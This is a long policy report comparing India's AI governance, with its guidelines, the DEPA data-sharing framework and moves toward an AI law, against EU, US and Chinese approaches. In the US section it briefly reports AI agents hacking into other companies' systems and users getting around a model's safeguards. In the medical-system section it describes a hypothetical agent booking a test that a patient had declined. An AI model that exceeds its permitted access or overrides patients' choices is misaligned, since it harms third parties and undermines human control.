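# India's approach to AI governance compared with those of the EU, the United States and China

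## How India governs AI through guidelines, existing law and technical tools

India has no law specifically on artificial intelligence (AI). Its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) uses existing laws on computers and personal data, non-binding guidelines, and technical systems that carry out legal requirements as they run. By contrast, the European Union adopted a general AI Act in 2024, successive US presidents have steered policy by executive order, and China has had binding rules for generative AI, which produces text and images, since 2023. In February 2026, the Indian government made labels on AI-made content compulsory, and by October the minister in charge was saying that the risks of AI called for a law.

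### The ministry and its two main laws

MeitY is responsible for both promoting and regulating AI, but other regulators oversee its use in their own fields. For example, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, oversees AI in finance.

The ministry's oldest instrument is the Information Technology Act, 2000 (IT Act), India's main law on computers and online platforms. Much of its effect on AI comes from Section 79, which protects an "intermediary" from liability for what its users post. An intermediary is a service that receives, stores or transmits electronic records for others, a category that includes social networks, search engines and even cyber cafes. To qualify for this protection, known as safe harbour, a service must not start the transmission, choose who receives it or modify the content, and it must meet duties of care that MeitY sets out in rules.

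A chatbot that composes its own answers does not easily meet that test. Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *India AI Governance Guidelines*, concluded that safe harbour would apparently not cover many systems that generate or modify content. They called for amending the IT Act to specify how the law classifies AI systems, what duties their makers have and who is liable when something goes wrong.

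The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 (DPDP Act) covers digital personal data. A company generally needs a person's consent to use their data, may use it only for the stated purpose, and should collect no more than that purpose requires. A Data Protection Board investigates breaches. These principles are hard to apply to AI training because a developer often cannot list in advance everything a model will do. The Guidelines leave several questions open, including how far developers may train on personal data that is already public and how wide the research exception is. The Act was not yet in force when the committee wrote because it depended on implementing rules, which the government notified later in November 2025, to take effect in phases.

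A year later, companies still had to look to the two Acts for their obligations. India Briefing's *How Do India's IT Act and DPDP Act Apply to Businesses* (2026), a guide for firms that use AI, covers data security and AI-generated content under those Acts.

### The Guidelines

MeitY released the India AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025, after about two years of preparation. In 2023 the government set up an advisory group under the Principal Scientific Adviser, its most senior scientific official. A subcommittee of that group wrote a draft. MeitY published it in January 2025 and received more than 2,500 submissions in response. In July 2025 the ministry appointed a new committee to review the comments and write the final text.

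Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, chaired the committee. Most of the other members came from MeitY, its AI programme and other parts of government. Rahul Matthan, a partner in a law firm, and Sharad Sharma, co-founder of the technology think tank iSPIRT, came from outside government. iSPIRT is also the organisation behind the data-sharing system that the committee picked to illustrate its technical approach.

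The text is based on seven principles, which the committee calls sutras, after the Sanskrit word for a short rule. Under these principles, AI should be trustworthy, put people first, treat them fairly, be designed so that they can understand it, and be safe, resilient and sustainable. Those who build and use it should be accountable for it, and innovation should generally come before restraint. The committee took all seven from an RBI committee's August 2025 report on AI in finance and reworded them to suit every sector.

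The principle of "Innovation over restraint" has attracted the most attention. The committee wrote that "responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint", but only when all other things are equal, so read literally, the principle is a tie-breaker and narrower than its title. The advice to regulators, which favours innovation more strongly, is to avoid mandatory approvals, licensing conditions and other heavy compliance requirements unless they judge them necessary, and to give priority to cases of "real and present harm".

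The recommendations fall into six areas:

- **Infrastructure:** wider access to data and computing power, and closer links between AI and India's public digital systems for identity and payments.
- **Capacity building:** training for citizens, officials, police and small businesses.
- **Policy and regulation:** a review of existing laws, then targeted amendments where the review finds gaps.
- **Risk mitigation:** a risk classification for Indian conditions, a national database of AI incidents that firms can report to without fear of penalties, and voluntary measures such as pledges, standards and audits.
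- **Accountability:** liability that depends on what a firm does, how risky the system is and how much care the firm took.
- **Institutions:** a coordinating group across government, an expert committee to advise it, and a well-resourced AI Safety Institute to test systems.

The first two areas are unusual in a regulatory text. They reflect a view that a country short of computing power and data has to build an AI industry while it governs one. The government has moved quickly here. AIKosh, the government's data platform, had 1,500 datasets at the end of August 2025, by the committee's count, and more than 9,500 by February 2026, according to the Press Information Bureau's summary, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026). The programme behind AIKosh also offered developers more than 38,000 specialised AI chips at subsidised rates.

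The committee preferred to regulate what people do with AI, through each sector's regulators, rather than the underlying technology. It judged that existing laws could deal with many of the risks and that India did not need a separate AI law "given the current assessment of risks". That wording left room for the committee to change its position, as did its action plan, which schedules amendments to existing laws for the medium term and new laws for the long term, as risks and capabilities develop. The committee also expects that regulators may make some voluntary measures binding as the industry matures.

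### DEPA for AI Training, a techno-legal tool

The most distinctive part of the approach is its use of what Indian officials call "techno-legal" tools, which are technical systems whose normal use carries out a legal requirement. A speed limiter in a lorry works on the same idea. It prevents the driver from exceeding the limit, so police have less need to check. In the committee's words, "digital architecture enforces what law requires". The committee recommended such tools where the regulatory aim is clear and many people stand to benefit, and wanted them to support laws and voluntary measures, not replace them.

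Its worked example is the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA). The original version runs in Indian finance and depends on individual consent. For example, when someone applies for a loan, a go-between called an Account Aggregator asks them to approve a digital consent record, which states what bank data the lender may see, for what purpose and for how long. The bank then sends the data. The applicant can revoke the consent, and the exchange leaves a trail that auditors can follow. However, iSPIRT's *DEPA Private Inferencing*, written by the system's own designers, acknowledges that once the lender has the data, neither the customer nor the bank has any technical means of seeing what the lender does with it.

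DEPA for AI Training relies on contracts and privacy technology instead of consent requests. A model learns from very large numbers of records, sometimes millions, and the designers argue that asking for consent on that scale is neither practical nor effective.

iSPIRT illustrates the process with three drug companies that are working on the same rare disease. Each has trial data on a few hundred patients, too few to train a good model of who responds to treatment. Pooling the data is difficult. The companies regard it as a trade secret, the patients gave consent only to the company that ran their own trial, and many of them are now out of reach.

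The companies first sign electronic contracts that software can read. These specify what each party contributes, what the developer may do with the data and which privacy safeguards apply. The system enforces those permissions automatically, blocking any use the contract does not allow.

Each company then encrypts its trial data and uploads it to a "confidential clean room", a sealed computing environment that uses security features of modern processors to hide its contents even from the cloud provider operating the machine. The hardware produces a cryptographic proof that the room is running as the parties agreed. The room decrypts the data only after checks confirm that the security and contract conditions are met.

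Training takes place inside the room under differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what a model can reveal about any one person. The software adds carefully measured random noise, so that the result comes out almost the same whether or not a given patient was in the data. In the standard definition, a training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set S of possible results,

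Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger protection. When ε is 0.1, including one patient's data can make any result at most about 1.1 times as likely, apart from the small allowance δ. Each round of training uses up part of a fixed "privacy budget", and training must stop when the budget runs out.

Only the finished model and its logs leave the room. The three companies never see one another's patient data, and only the authorised developer can decrypt the model. Auditors can use the logs to trace which data was used to train the model and on what terms.

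The system therefore builds in mostly contract law between institutions, and no patient makes a fresh choice. iSPIRT argues that consent to data sharing is unnecessary because no third party ever receives the raw data. Good engineering cannot prove this legal claim, which depends on how the Data Protection Board and the courts read the DPDP Act, including the exceptions that the committee left open.

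The committee also admitted that privacy technology can lower a model's performance on some benchmarks, because the noise that hides individuals also obscures real patterns. It acknowledged too that DEPA has little influence once a model has been trained. A bank could train a credit model in full compliance and then use it to reject applicants unfairly, and the clean room would not prevent this. The Guidelines therefore call for bias audits, transparency requirements and sector rules alongside DEPA.

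The training system is also still unfinished. On the code page for iSPIRT's *DEPA for Training*, the developers describe their implementation as work in progress and tell users not to run it in production. A related system, which applies a finished model to one customer's data at a time, is already in use. A bank and a financial technology firm use it to check whether the firm's customers already have accounts at the bank, and it answered more than 2 million such queries in its first two weeks. However, matching customer records is a much simpler task than training a model across hospitals.

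MeitY developed the training version of DEPA further in a handbook it prepared with iSPIRT. S. Krishnan, the ministry's most senior civil servant, unveiled it in Bengaluru on 30 October 2026, and the official announcement followed the next day. According to Business Standard's *India proposes framework to unlock data for AI training, protect privacy* (2026), the handbook describes a "Data Deadlock" in which hospitals, banks and public agencies hold useful data but have little reason to share it and several reasons not to. It proposes a data exchange platform, electronic contracts, secure data environments and differential privacy as the remedy. It also distinguishes the two versions of DEPA more clearly than the Guidelines did. The Account Aggregator version moves one person's data with consent, while the training version handles bulk data from which the provider has removed identities. The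 handbook adds the other safeguards because others can often re-identify people in such data.

According to the release in Business Standard's *MeitY launches DEPA handbook to enable secure data sharing for AI training* (2026), DEPA will also keep records of where data came from, what permissions came with it and how developers used it throughout training. At the launch, Ajay Kumar Sood, the Principal Scientific Adviser, summed up the design by saying that the model travels to the data. The drug-company example doesn't fully fit that description, because the encrypted data also travels to the clean room.

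The handbook's economic claims need more caution. It puts the potential value to India's economy at $500 billion by 2030 and links the framework to a shortfall of 20 to 25 trillion rupees in credit for small businesses. But the framework is still a draft, and *India's DEPA Framework* (Abrar, 2026) reported that pilots in finance and healthcare were still being planned. Until they run, nobody knows how much the noise will reduce accuracy on Indian data, or whether banks and hospitals will join.

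### The AI Governance and Economic Group

Because India leaves enforcement to many regulators, the committee proposed a small, permanent AI Governance Group to keep them consistent. On 13 April 2026 MeitY created the body as the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG), with a different membership. The table compares the illustrative membership proposed in the Guidelines with the list in MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026).

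| | Proposed group, November 2025 | AIGEG, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Principal Scientific Adviser | Minister of Electronics and IT, with the Minister of State as vice chair |
| Ministries and departments | MeitY, Home Affairs, External Affairs, Science and Technology, Telecommunications | MeitY, Economic Affairs, Science and Technology, Telecommunications |
| Regulators | Telecoms, competition and data protection regulators, plus sector bodies such as the RBI and the securities regulator | None |
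| Advisers and others | NITI Aayog (the government's policy think tank) and the Principal Scientific Adviser's office | NITI Aayog, the Principal Scientific Adviser, the Chief Economic Adviser and the National Security Council Secretariat |

The Principal Scientific Adviser went from chair to ordinary member, a politician took the chair, and the regulators were dropped. IndiaAI, the government's AI programme, said the regulators would keep their roles in their own domains, and the AIGEG can consult them. But the group's first task is to coordinate policy across ministries and regulators, and those who will have to enforce that policy in banking, telecoms or data protection are not members. The group is also less independent of government than the committee suggested, since its chair heads the ministry that promotes the AI industry.

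The AIGEG's tasks give more weight to economics than the committee's proposal did. Most repeat the proposal, such as studying gaps in regulation and holding firms to local laws. The three new tasks are to draw up a ten-year roadmap for using AI, assess effects on jobs in advance, and sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer". The sorting depends on whether the data, skills and legal framework are ready, and on whether workers can adjust. It resembles a risk classification, but it ranks uses mainly by how prepared the country is, and potential harm to individuals is at most one factor.

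### The move towards an AI law

The government held to the Guidelines' view for some months after they came out, telling Parliament on 19 December 2025 that India did not need a single law on AI. The first public sign of a shift came in July 2026, when the IT Secretary said the time for such a law had probably come.

The minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, went further on 8 October, promising a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month, with safety as its main subject and deepfakes as a leading concern. His remarks in IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) also show that he meant to keep much of the existing approach. He said that legislation alone could not govern AI, that "we have to bring a techno-legal solution", and that industry would have to take primary responsibility for the risks. Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper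 within a month* (2026) described the paper as the foundation for a techno-legal regulatory framework.

At a conference in New Delhi on 23 October, Vaishnaw said that AI's risks now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). He said the government would seek the views of citizens and industry in the coming weeks. Less than a year earlier, the committee had placed new laws at the end of its plan.

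On 6 December, four weeks after the deadline, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the paper was late, amid international concern about AI and encryption. The ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced models. That explanation is awkward for both sides of the argument, because fast-moving models are a reason to want binding rules soon and also the reason the committee gave for choosing flexible guidelines over fixed ones.

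That committee's Guidelines argue for beginning without a law largely because voluntary measures can change quickly while an industry is young, and experience with them can supply the evidence for binding rules later. This argument is reasonable as long as someone collects the evidence, so the incident database and the risk classification matter more than their place in a long list of recommendations suggests.

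Much of the case against this approach comes from the government. PIB's February 2026 summary acknowledges that voluntary frameworks have no legal force, and that it is unclear how liability is divided among a system's developer, the business that deploys it and the person who uses it. People who suffer harm often lack an accessible way to complain, and regulators see little of how firms design their systems. A statute could settle who is liable and require firms to hear complaints and disclose more, but it could not guarantee the predictable and timely enforcement that the committee says India's existing laws depend on.

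## India's reliance on older laws and the EU's AI Act

The European Union (EU) already has the kind of statute that India's government is now considering. Its AI Act became law in August 2024 and covers almost every sector, with stricter duties for uses that could do more harm. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current text, the Act applies to anyone who puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based. An Indian developer that sells to a German employer therefore has to comply.

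### How the AI Act works

The EU's AI Act bans a few practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work and in schools, and the bulk collection of facial images to build recognition databases.

Most of the AI Act's requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs an independent check under EU safety law, such as many medical devices, or if it has a use listed in the Act, including some in hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and border control.

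Transparency duties are lighter. For example, people must be able to tell when they are talking to a chatbot. Developers of general-purpose models, the large models on which other companies build products, must document their models, pass information to those companies, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If training took more than 10^25 computing operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must also test it against attacks and misuse, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

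National authorities enforce most of the AI Act, while the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended the Office's supervision to most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and to AI inside very large online platforms and search engines.

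The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, and its biggest change was to postpone the high-risk duties. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* reflects this change and puts the last milestone at 2 August 2028. A separate Commission Q&A page gives 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. The table sets these dates beside the maximum fines listed in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026).

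| Part of the Act | Applies from | In force in December 2026? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Yes | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 (August 2027 for models already on the market) | Yes, for newer models | €15 million or 3% |
| Transparency | 2 August 2026 | Yes | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk: listed uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 (originally August 2026) | No | €15 million or 3% |
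| High-risk: regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 (originally August 2027) | No | €15 million or 3% |

The Omnibus also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent and systems that make child sexual abuse material. The maker of a general image tool violates these bans only if such output is foreseeable and the tool lacks reasonable safeguards. Both bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

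### A hiring tool in the EU

Suppose a company sells a tool that reads CVs and ranks job applicants. The company trained the tool on past hiring decisions, and the tool learned to mark applicants down for career gaps and certain home addresses. This lowers the scores of women who took time off to raise children, people who have been ill, and people from neighbourhoods where minorities live.

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that employment is among the listed uses, so the tool is high-risk. Before selling it, the maker will have to manage its risks, examine the training data for bias, write technical documentation and test its accuracy and security. The maker will also have to build in automatic logging and design the tool so that a person can understand and override its rankings. It also needs a quality management system and a conformity assessment, a formal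 check that the product meets the Act's requirements. For hiring tools, the maker can carry out that check itself.

The employer will have to follow the maker's instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, monitor the tool and keep its logs. It must also tell applicants and its workers' representatives that it is using the tool.

None of these duties applies until 2 December 2027. It is less clear whether the applicant already has a right under the Act to an explanation of the decision. That right is in a later chapter, which the Omnibus's explanation of the delay does not mention. But it covers only decisions that rely on high-risk systems, and the rule defining those systems is among the postponed provisions.

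The duties that apply today are narrower. The maker and the employer must both support their staff's understanding of AI, though the Omnibus weakened this duty. Neither may use a banned practice, such as scoring a worker's emotions. If a chatbot interviews applicants, they must know that it is a chatbot, but this requirement does not cover a tool that only sorts CVs.

For now, a rejected applicant in Munich depends mostly on older law, much as an applicant in India does. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts fully automated decisions and generally gives people a right to human review where such decisions are allowed. An employer cannot always avoid these rules by having a manager approve an automated ranking. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's top court held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on it. EU equality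 law also bans discrimination in recruitment based on sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. It binds private employers and covers neutral-looking criteria, such as career gaps, that put one group at a disadvantage without good reason.

Some hiring tools may be exempt from the new duties even after 2027. If a maker lawfully sells one unit of a model before the deadline, the European Union lets it keep selling that model without meeting the duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. This gives makers a reason to launch early, though the exemption may matter less for software that changes often.

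### The same tool in India

Annexure 4 of the *India AI Governance Guidelines* lists four statutes that could apply to "discrimination in hiring decisions using AI recruitment tools". It calls the list illustrative and does not explain how the statutes would work. Their main provisions are much narrower than EU equality law.

| Statute | Whom it protects | Does it bind private employers? | Would it cover a biased ranking? |
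|---|---|---|---|
| Rights of Persons with Disabilities Act, 2016 | People with disabilities | Only in part. Its general ban on discrimination names no type of employer, but its specific ban on job discrimination names only government establishments | Probably, because it defines discrimination by effect as well as purpose |
| Transgender Persons (Protection of Rights) Act, 2019 | Transgender people | Yes | Yes, since it covers recruitment, but its criminal penalties do not extend to hiring |
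| Code on Wages, 2019 | Mainly women, through a ban on sex discrimination | Yes | Possibly. It covers recruitment for the same or similar work, but does not define discrimination |
| Scheduled Castes and the Scheduled Tribes (Prevention of Atrocities) Act, 1989 | Members of the castes and tribes that the Constitution lists as historically disadvantaged | It applies to people outside those groups, including private employers | Doubtful. It is a criminal law against acts such as boycotts and obstructing someone from taking a job, which fits poorly with a statistical bias nobody intended |

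A transgender applicant to a private company in Pune has the clearest claim of the four. A woman whom the tool marked down for a career gap would have to persuade a court that penalising such gaps is sex discrimination. A disabled applicant would have to rely on the general ban. A Dalit applicant, from one of the Scheduled Castes, would have to show that a biased score counts as one of the listed crimes.

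Other applicants have no claim under any of these statutes, including those whom the tool marks down for their religion, age, sexual orientation or home region, or for belonging to a disadvantaged caste outside the Scheduled list. The Constitution's guarantee of equal opportunity in public employment does not help someone applying to a private company. Even protected applicants may never learn that software ranked them, because none of the four statutes requires an employer to tell them.

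The DPDP Act adds little. As Darapaneni and colleagues point out, it has no equivalent of the GDPR's rule on automated decisions. The Act gives people the right to get information about their data, to have it corrected or erased, and to have a complaint heard. A company must also ensure that any data it will use to make a decision about someone is accurate and complete. An applicant could therefore object if the tool misread the dates on her CV, but the Act gives her no right to contest the ranking if the tool read them correctly and then penalised her for the gap.

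Most of those duties have not begun either, because the Act's main obligations do not start until May 2027. The Data Protection Board still had no chairperson or members when Darapaneni and colleagues wrote in 2026.

In December 2026, employers in India and the EU can use the tool without meeting any AI-specific hiring rules. The difference today comes from Europe's broader equality and data protection laws. India could close much of that gap with a general law against discrimination in private employment, which would not need to mention AI.

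### Pattanaik's case for a law that binds the state

Governments, like employers, use software to make decisions about people. Pattanaik (2026), in *From Guidelines to Law*, argued that India needs an AI Act that holds the government to the same standard as business.

Pattanaik's main evidence is Samagra Vedika, a platform that the southern state of Telangana used to help decide who should receive welfare. A widow in Hyderabad lost her family's subsidised rice because the system confused her late husband, a rickshaw puller, with a man of a similar name who owned a car, and officials accepted the result. Drawing on a 2024 Al Jazeera report, Pattanaik wrote that nobody explained the decision to her, no official had to check it, and no law required an explanation or a check. The system dropped thousands of families, who then had to prove they were poor enough to qualify.

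Indian courts can require officials to give people a hearing before taking away a benefit, and the country's food security law provides for complaints offices. But a family usually uses these remedies after its rice ration has stopped, and it has to know what went wrong. An AI law could require the state to test its data matching beforehand and have an official check each cancellation.

Pattanaik also objects to how India makes its rules. Almost all target platforms and private companies, and most rest on powers the IT Act gives the executive. One ministry can issue such rules without a vote in Parliament and reverse them just as easily. In March 2024, for instance, MeitY told companies to get permission before releasing "unreliable" models, then dropped the requirement about two weeks later after industry objected.

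The DPDP Act strengthens his argument, because the government can exempt state bodies from it on grounds such as public order. Darapaneni and colleagues think this power is wide enough to cover a state health department. By contrast, the EU Act's high-risk list includes AI systems used in decisions about public benefits. A welfare agency there will have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before it uses such a system, although this duty also does not apply until December 2027.

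Pattanaik wants India to adopt the EU Act's risk-based design without copying the whole Act. He would combine that design with India's experience of public digital systems and learn from Europe's mistakes.

### MeitY's reasons for waiting and the EU's delay

MeitY's committee cited "constraints on regulatory capacity" in the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, in addition to the youth of the industry and the wish for evidence of harm before regulating. It cited these constraints mainly as a reason for ministries and regulators to work together, but a shortage of skilled regulators would also make any ambitious law hard to enforce.

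These reasons are stronger for private companies than for the state, because heavy rules might drive away a young industry but not a welfare department. Samagra Vedika had supplied some of the evidence of harm that the committee wanted, and the Al Jazeera report came out almost two years before the Guidelines. Capacity is the harder problem, since a state government that cannot check a computer match may also struggle to audit the system that made it.

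The EU's experience makes the capacity argument more convincing. The EU said it postponed the high-risk duties mainly because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise them. Starting on time would have cost companies far more than expected. If the EU could not get the standards and authorities ready in two years, India has good reason to doubt that it could do so faster.

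The EU's Omnibus delayed the duties but kept them, set new fixed dates for them and added bans. It also left the transparency duties largely on schedule. The delay therefore does not show that the duties were a mistake. India's Guidelines set no date for binding duties.

Late standards do not fully explain the delay either. A maker may need a standard to know how to measure a hiring tool's accuracy, but an employer does not need one to tell applicants that it uses the tool, and the EU postponed both duties together. The delay is therefore a good argument for having standards and regulators in place before complex product rules start, but a weak one against simpler duties, such as telling people about a decision, explaining it and having an official review it. Those duties would have helped the widow in Hyderabad.

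### Non-binding rules in the Global South

Many other countries also rely on non-binding rules for AI. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries and recorded which areas of AI policy, such as children's rights or labour protection, each government's frameworks covered. Non-binding frameworks accounted for 78% of this coverage in the Global South, compared with 42% in the Global North. Since the first edition, the average number of areas covered by countries in the Global South had risen from 2.5 to 4.7, mostly through non-binding documents.

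Adams and colleagues accept that such documents can set priorities, build agreement and prepare the way for stronger rules. But without law behind them, these documents cannot give people enforceable rights or hold governments and companies responsible for harm. The researchers link the pattern to governments' wish to attract investment and their dependence on foreign technology companies. Both pressures are visible in India, where the Guidelines put growth and investment near the centre of the policy.

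Northern countries accounted for 67 of the 76 new cases of binding coverage, but 51 of those 67 came mainly from the EU AI Act, which the index counted separately for each of 21 member states and across several policy areas. Many of the Act's duties did not yet apply when the data closed on 30 September 2025. India released the Guidelines five weeks later, so the index does not assess them.

The index found evidence that binding rules were implemented in only 55% of cases worldwide and 45% in the South. Still, a developing country can choose to legislate, as Peru did in September 2025 with a binding decree that bans some manipulative uses of AI and requires human rights assessments for high-risk systems, including those used in hiring.

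### Six regimes applied to one medical system

A binding law can also fail to cover the point at which an AI system does harm. Darapaneni and colleagues tested this by applying six regimes to a hypothetical system called MedScan AI. It reads chest X-rays, looks up the patient's record and drafts a referral. In an Indian health centre with no doctor on duty, it also books follow-ups and orders tests by itself in cases defined as low-risk. AI that acts in this way is called "agentic".

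They divided the system into eight layers. Four belong to ordinary AI: the source data, the retrieval of records, the model and its output. The other four matter most for agentic AI: memory, the agent that links the steps together, the actions it takes, and the feedback that returns as new data. They then scored each regime on each layer:

- **0:** no provision reaches the layer
- **1:** a provision reaches it only indirectly, or through voluntary guidance
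- **2:** a general duty reaches it
- **3:** a specific, enforceable duty reaches it

The averages below follow from their scores for the individual layers.

| Regime | Ordinary AI layers | Agentic AI layers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 2.25 | 1.00 |
| India (DPDP Act and its rules) | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| US federal and state law | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| China's AI rules | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| NIST frameworks (voluntary US guidance) | 2.50 | 1.25 |
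| ISO/IEC 42001 (voluntary international standard) | 1.50 | 1.25 |

The EU scored well above India on the ordinary layers and only slightly above it on the agentic ones. Both scored zero for the agent itself, because neither has rules on how much authority an organisation may give an agent. Darapaneni and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads in a patient's notes that she declines further testing and books the test anyway. In their view, a hospital could follow every rule that applies to it and still have nothing to prevent the mistake or record why it happened.

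The exact numbers deserve less weight than this gap. The three researchers assigned the scores from their own reading of the rules, and averaging them assumes that each step on the scale is equally large. They also applied the scale inconsistently, giving the NIST frameworks 3 for both the model and its output when voluntary guidance should score at most 1. India's row leaves out its medical device rules and its 2026 labelling rules, which may make its coverage look thinner than it is. The EU's coverage may look fuller than it is, because its row gives full credit for high-risk duties that will not apply to a medical device like MedScan until August 2028.

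## India's voluntary measures and US executive orders

Like India, the United States has no general national AI law, though several states have passed AI laws. Both national governments ask companies to do things that no statute requires. But the US government has far more power over the companies it asks, and in June 2026 its use of that power led one developer to switch off a new model worldwide.

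### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies, which can cover what they buy, which rules they review and whom they sue. It can place duties on a company only where Congress has already given the president or an agency that power. It cannot repeal a statute, and a later president can revoke it with a signature.

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 mostly gave tasks to federal agencies, such as writing standards for safety tests. To impose duties on companies, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. Developers had to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and share their safety test results. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto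 Licensing System* (2026), the order contained only two main categories of regulation on AI and cloud companies. President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The reporting duties and the work on testing standards ended with it, as the Takshashila Institution's *State of AI Governance, 2025* records.

Trump's own policy has come in several steps.

| Date | Step | Main content |
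|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2025 | Order 14179 | Tells agencies to undo actions under Biden's order that hinder AI development, and calls for an action plan |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Lists more than 90 federal actions to speed up innovation, build infrastructure and promote US technology abroad |
| 11 December 2025 | Order 14365 | Directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court |
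| 2 June 2026 | Order 14409 | Sets up voluntary government checks of advanced models before release |
| 29 September 2026 | Order 14434 | Tells agencies to call AI "super intelligence" |

The Action Plan affects companies partly through government purchasing. Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) lists a requirement that federal agencies buy frontier models (the most capable current general-purpose models) only if the models reflect "objective truth". This requirement does not bind developers that sell nothing to the government.

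A president cannot cancel a state law, so Order 14365 created a task force to sue states and made some federal grants conditional on states not enforcing AI laws that conflict with federal policy. Order 14434 changed even less for companies. Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) explains that the new term, "super intelligence", covers the existing legal definition of AI, which stays the same until Congress amends it.

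### Voluntary checks and export controls

Order 14409 is the closest American parallel to India's voluntary measures. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes a process in which the National Security Agency runs classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. If the model is powerful enough, its developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. By its own terms, the order authorises no mandatory licence or permit. But because the tests are classified, a developer may not know in advance whether its model will qualify.

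Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department showed that it could also compel a developer. Anthropic had given the government early access to its new model, Fable 5, and had worked with officials to reduce the risks. Reports then emerged that users could get around the model's safeguards. On 12 June the department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, and DW reported that this included Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not limit access to US citizens, so it disabled the models for everyone.

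The department lifted the controls on 30 June. In a letter reported by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman for Reuters, the Commerce Secretary said that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for future models. He also reserved the right to require a licence again if Anthropic broke its commitments.

On 26 June, while the controls on Anthropic's models were still in place, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It waited until July for approval to release the model more widely. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, concludes that the voluntary scheme has in effect become a licensing system. It adds that officials completed the detailed framework in August and declined to publish it. A single use of export controls is weak evidence for a permanent system, and the think tank accepts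 that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But HSF Kramer, a law firm that advises companies, also sees the threat of sudden export controls as a significant risk for any developer that stays out of the scheme.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it. Later White House statements list xAI under its parent company, SpaceX. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" in the accord's title simply means AI.

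In the one-page Accord, the companies promise to work with independent auditors, who will assess whether AI systems behave as their designers intended. They also promise to work to stop their systems from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump called the document "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described it as industry self-regulation with a vague reference to future laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

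The original text had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed to some at a meeting with the government's AI task force, and Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

- **By 31 December 2026:** form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

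These deadlines are real but easy to meet. A company must hire its auditor by the end of December, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The White House wording, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, refers to "minimum internal standards", which appears to let each company write its own.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the task force would also consult consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. India gave the equivalent job to its technology minister. The choice reflects a difference in priorities, as recent US checks on frontier models grew out of fears about hacking and national security, while India's coordinating group has a large economic role.

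### What India asks of companies

The *India AI Governance Guidelines* ask companies to publish transparency reports, give people a way to complain, and adopt voluntary principles and standards. The reports should assess the risk of harm in India, and companies can share sensitive parts with regulators in confidence. The committee also suggested self-certification, in which a company declares that it meets a standard, with audits to check such claims.

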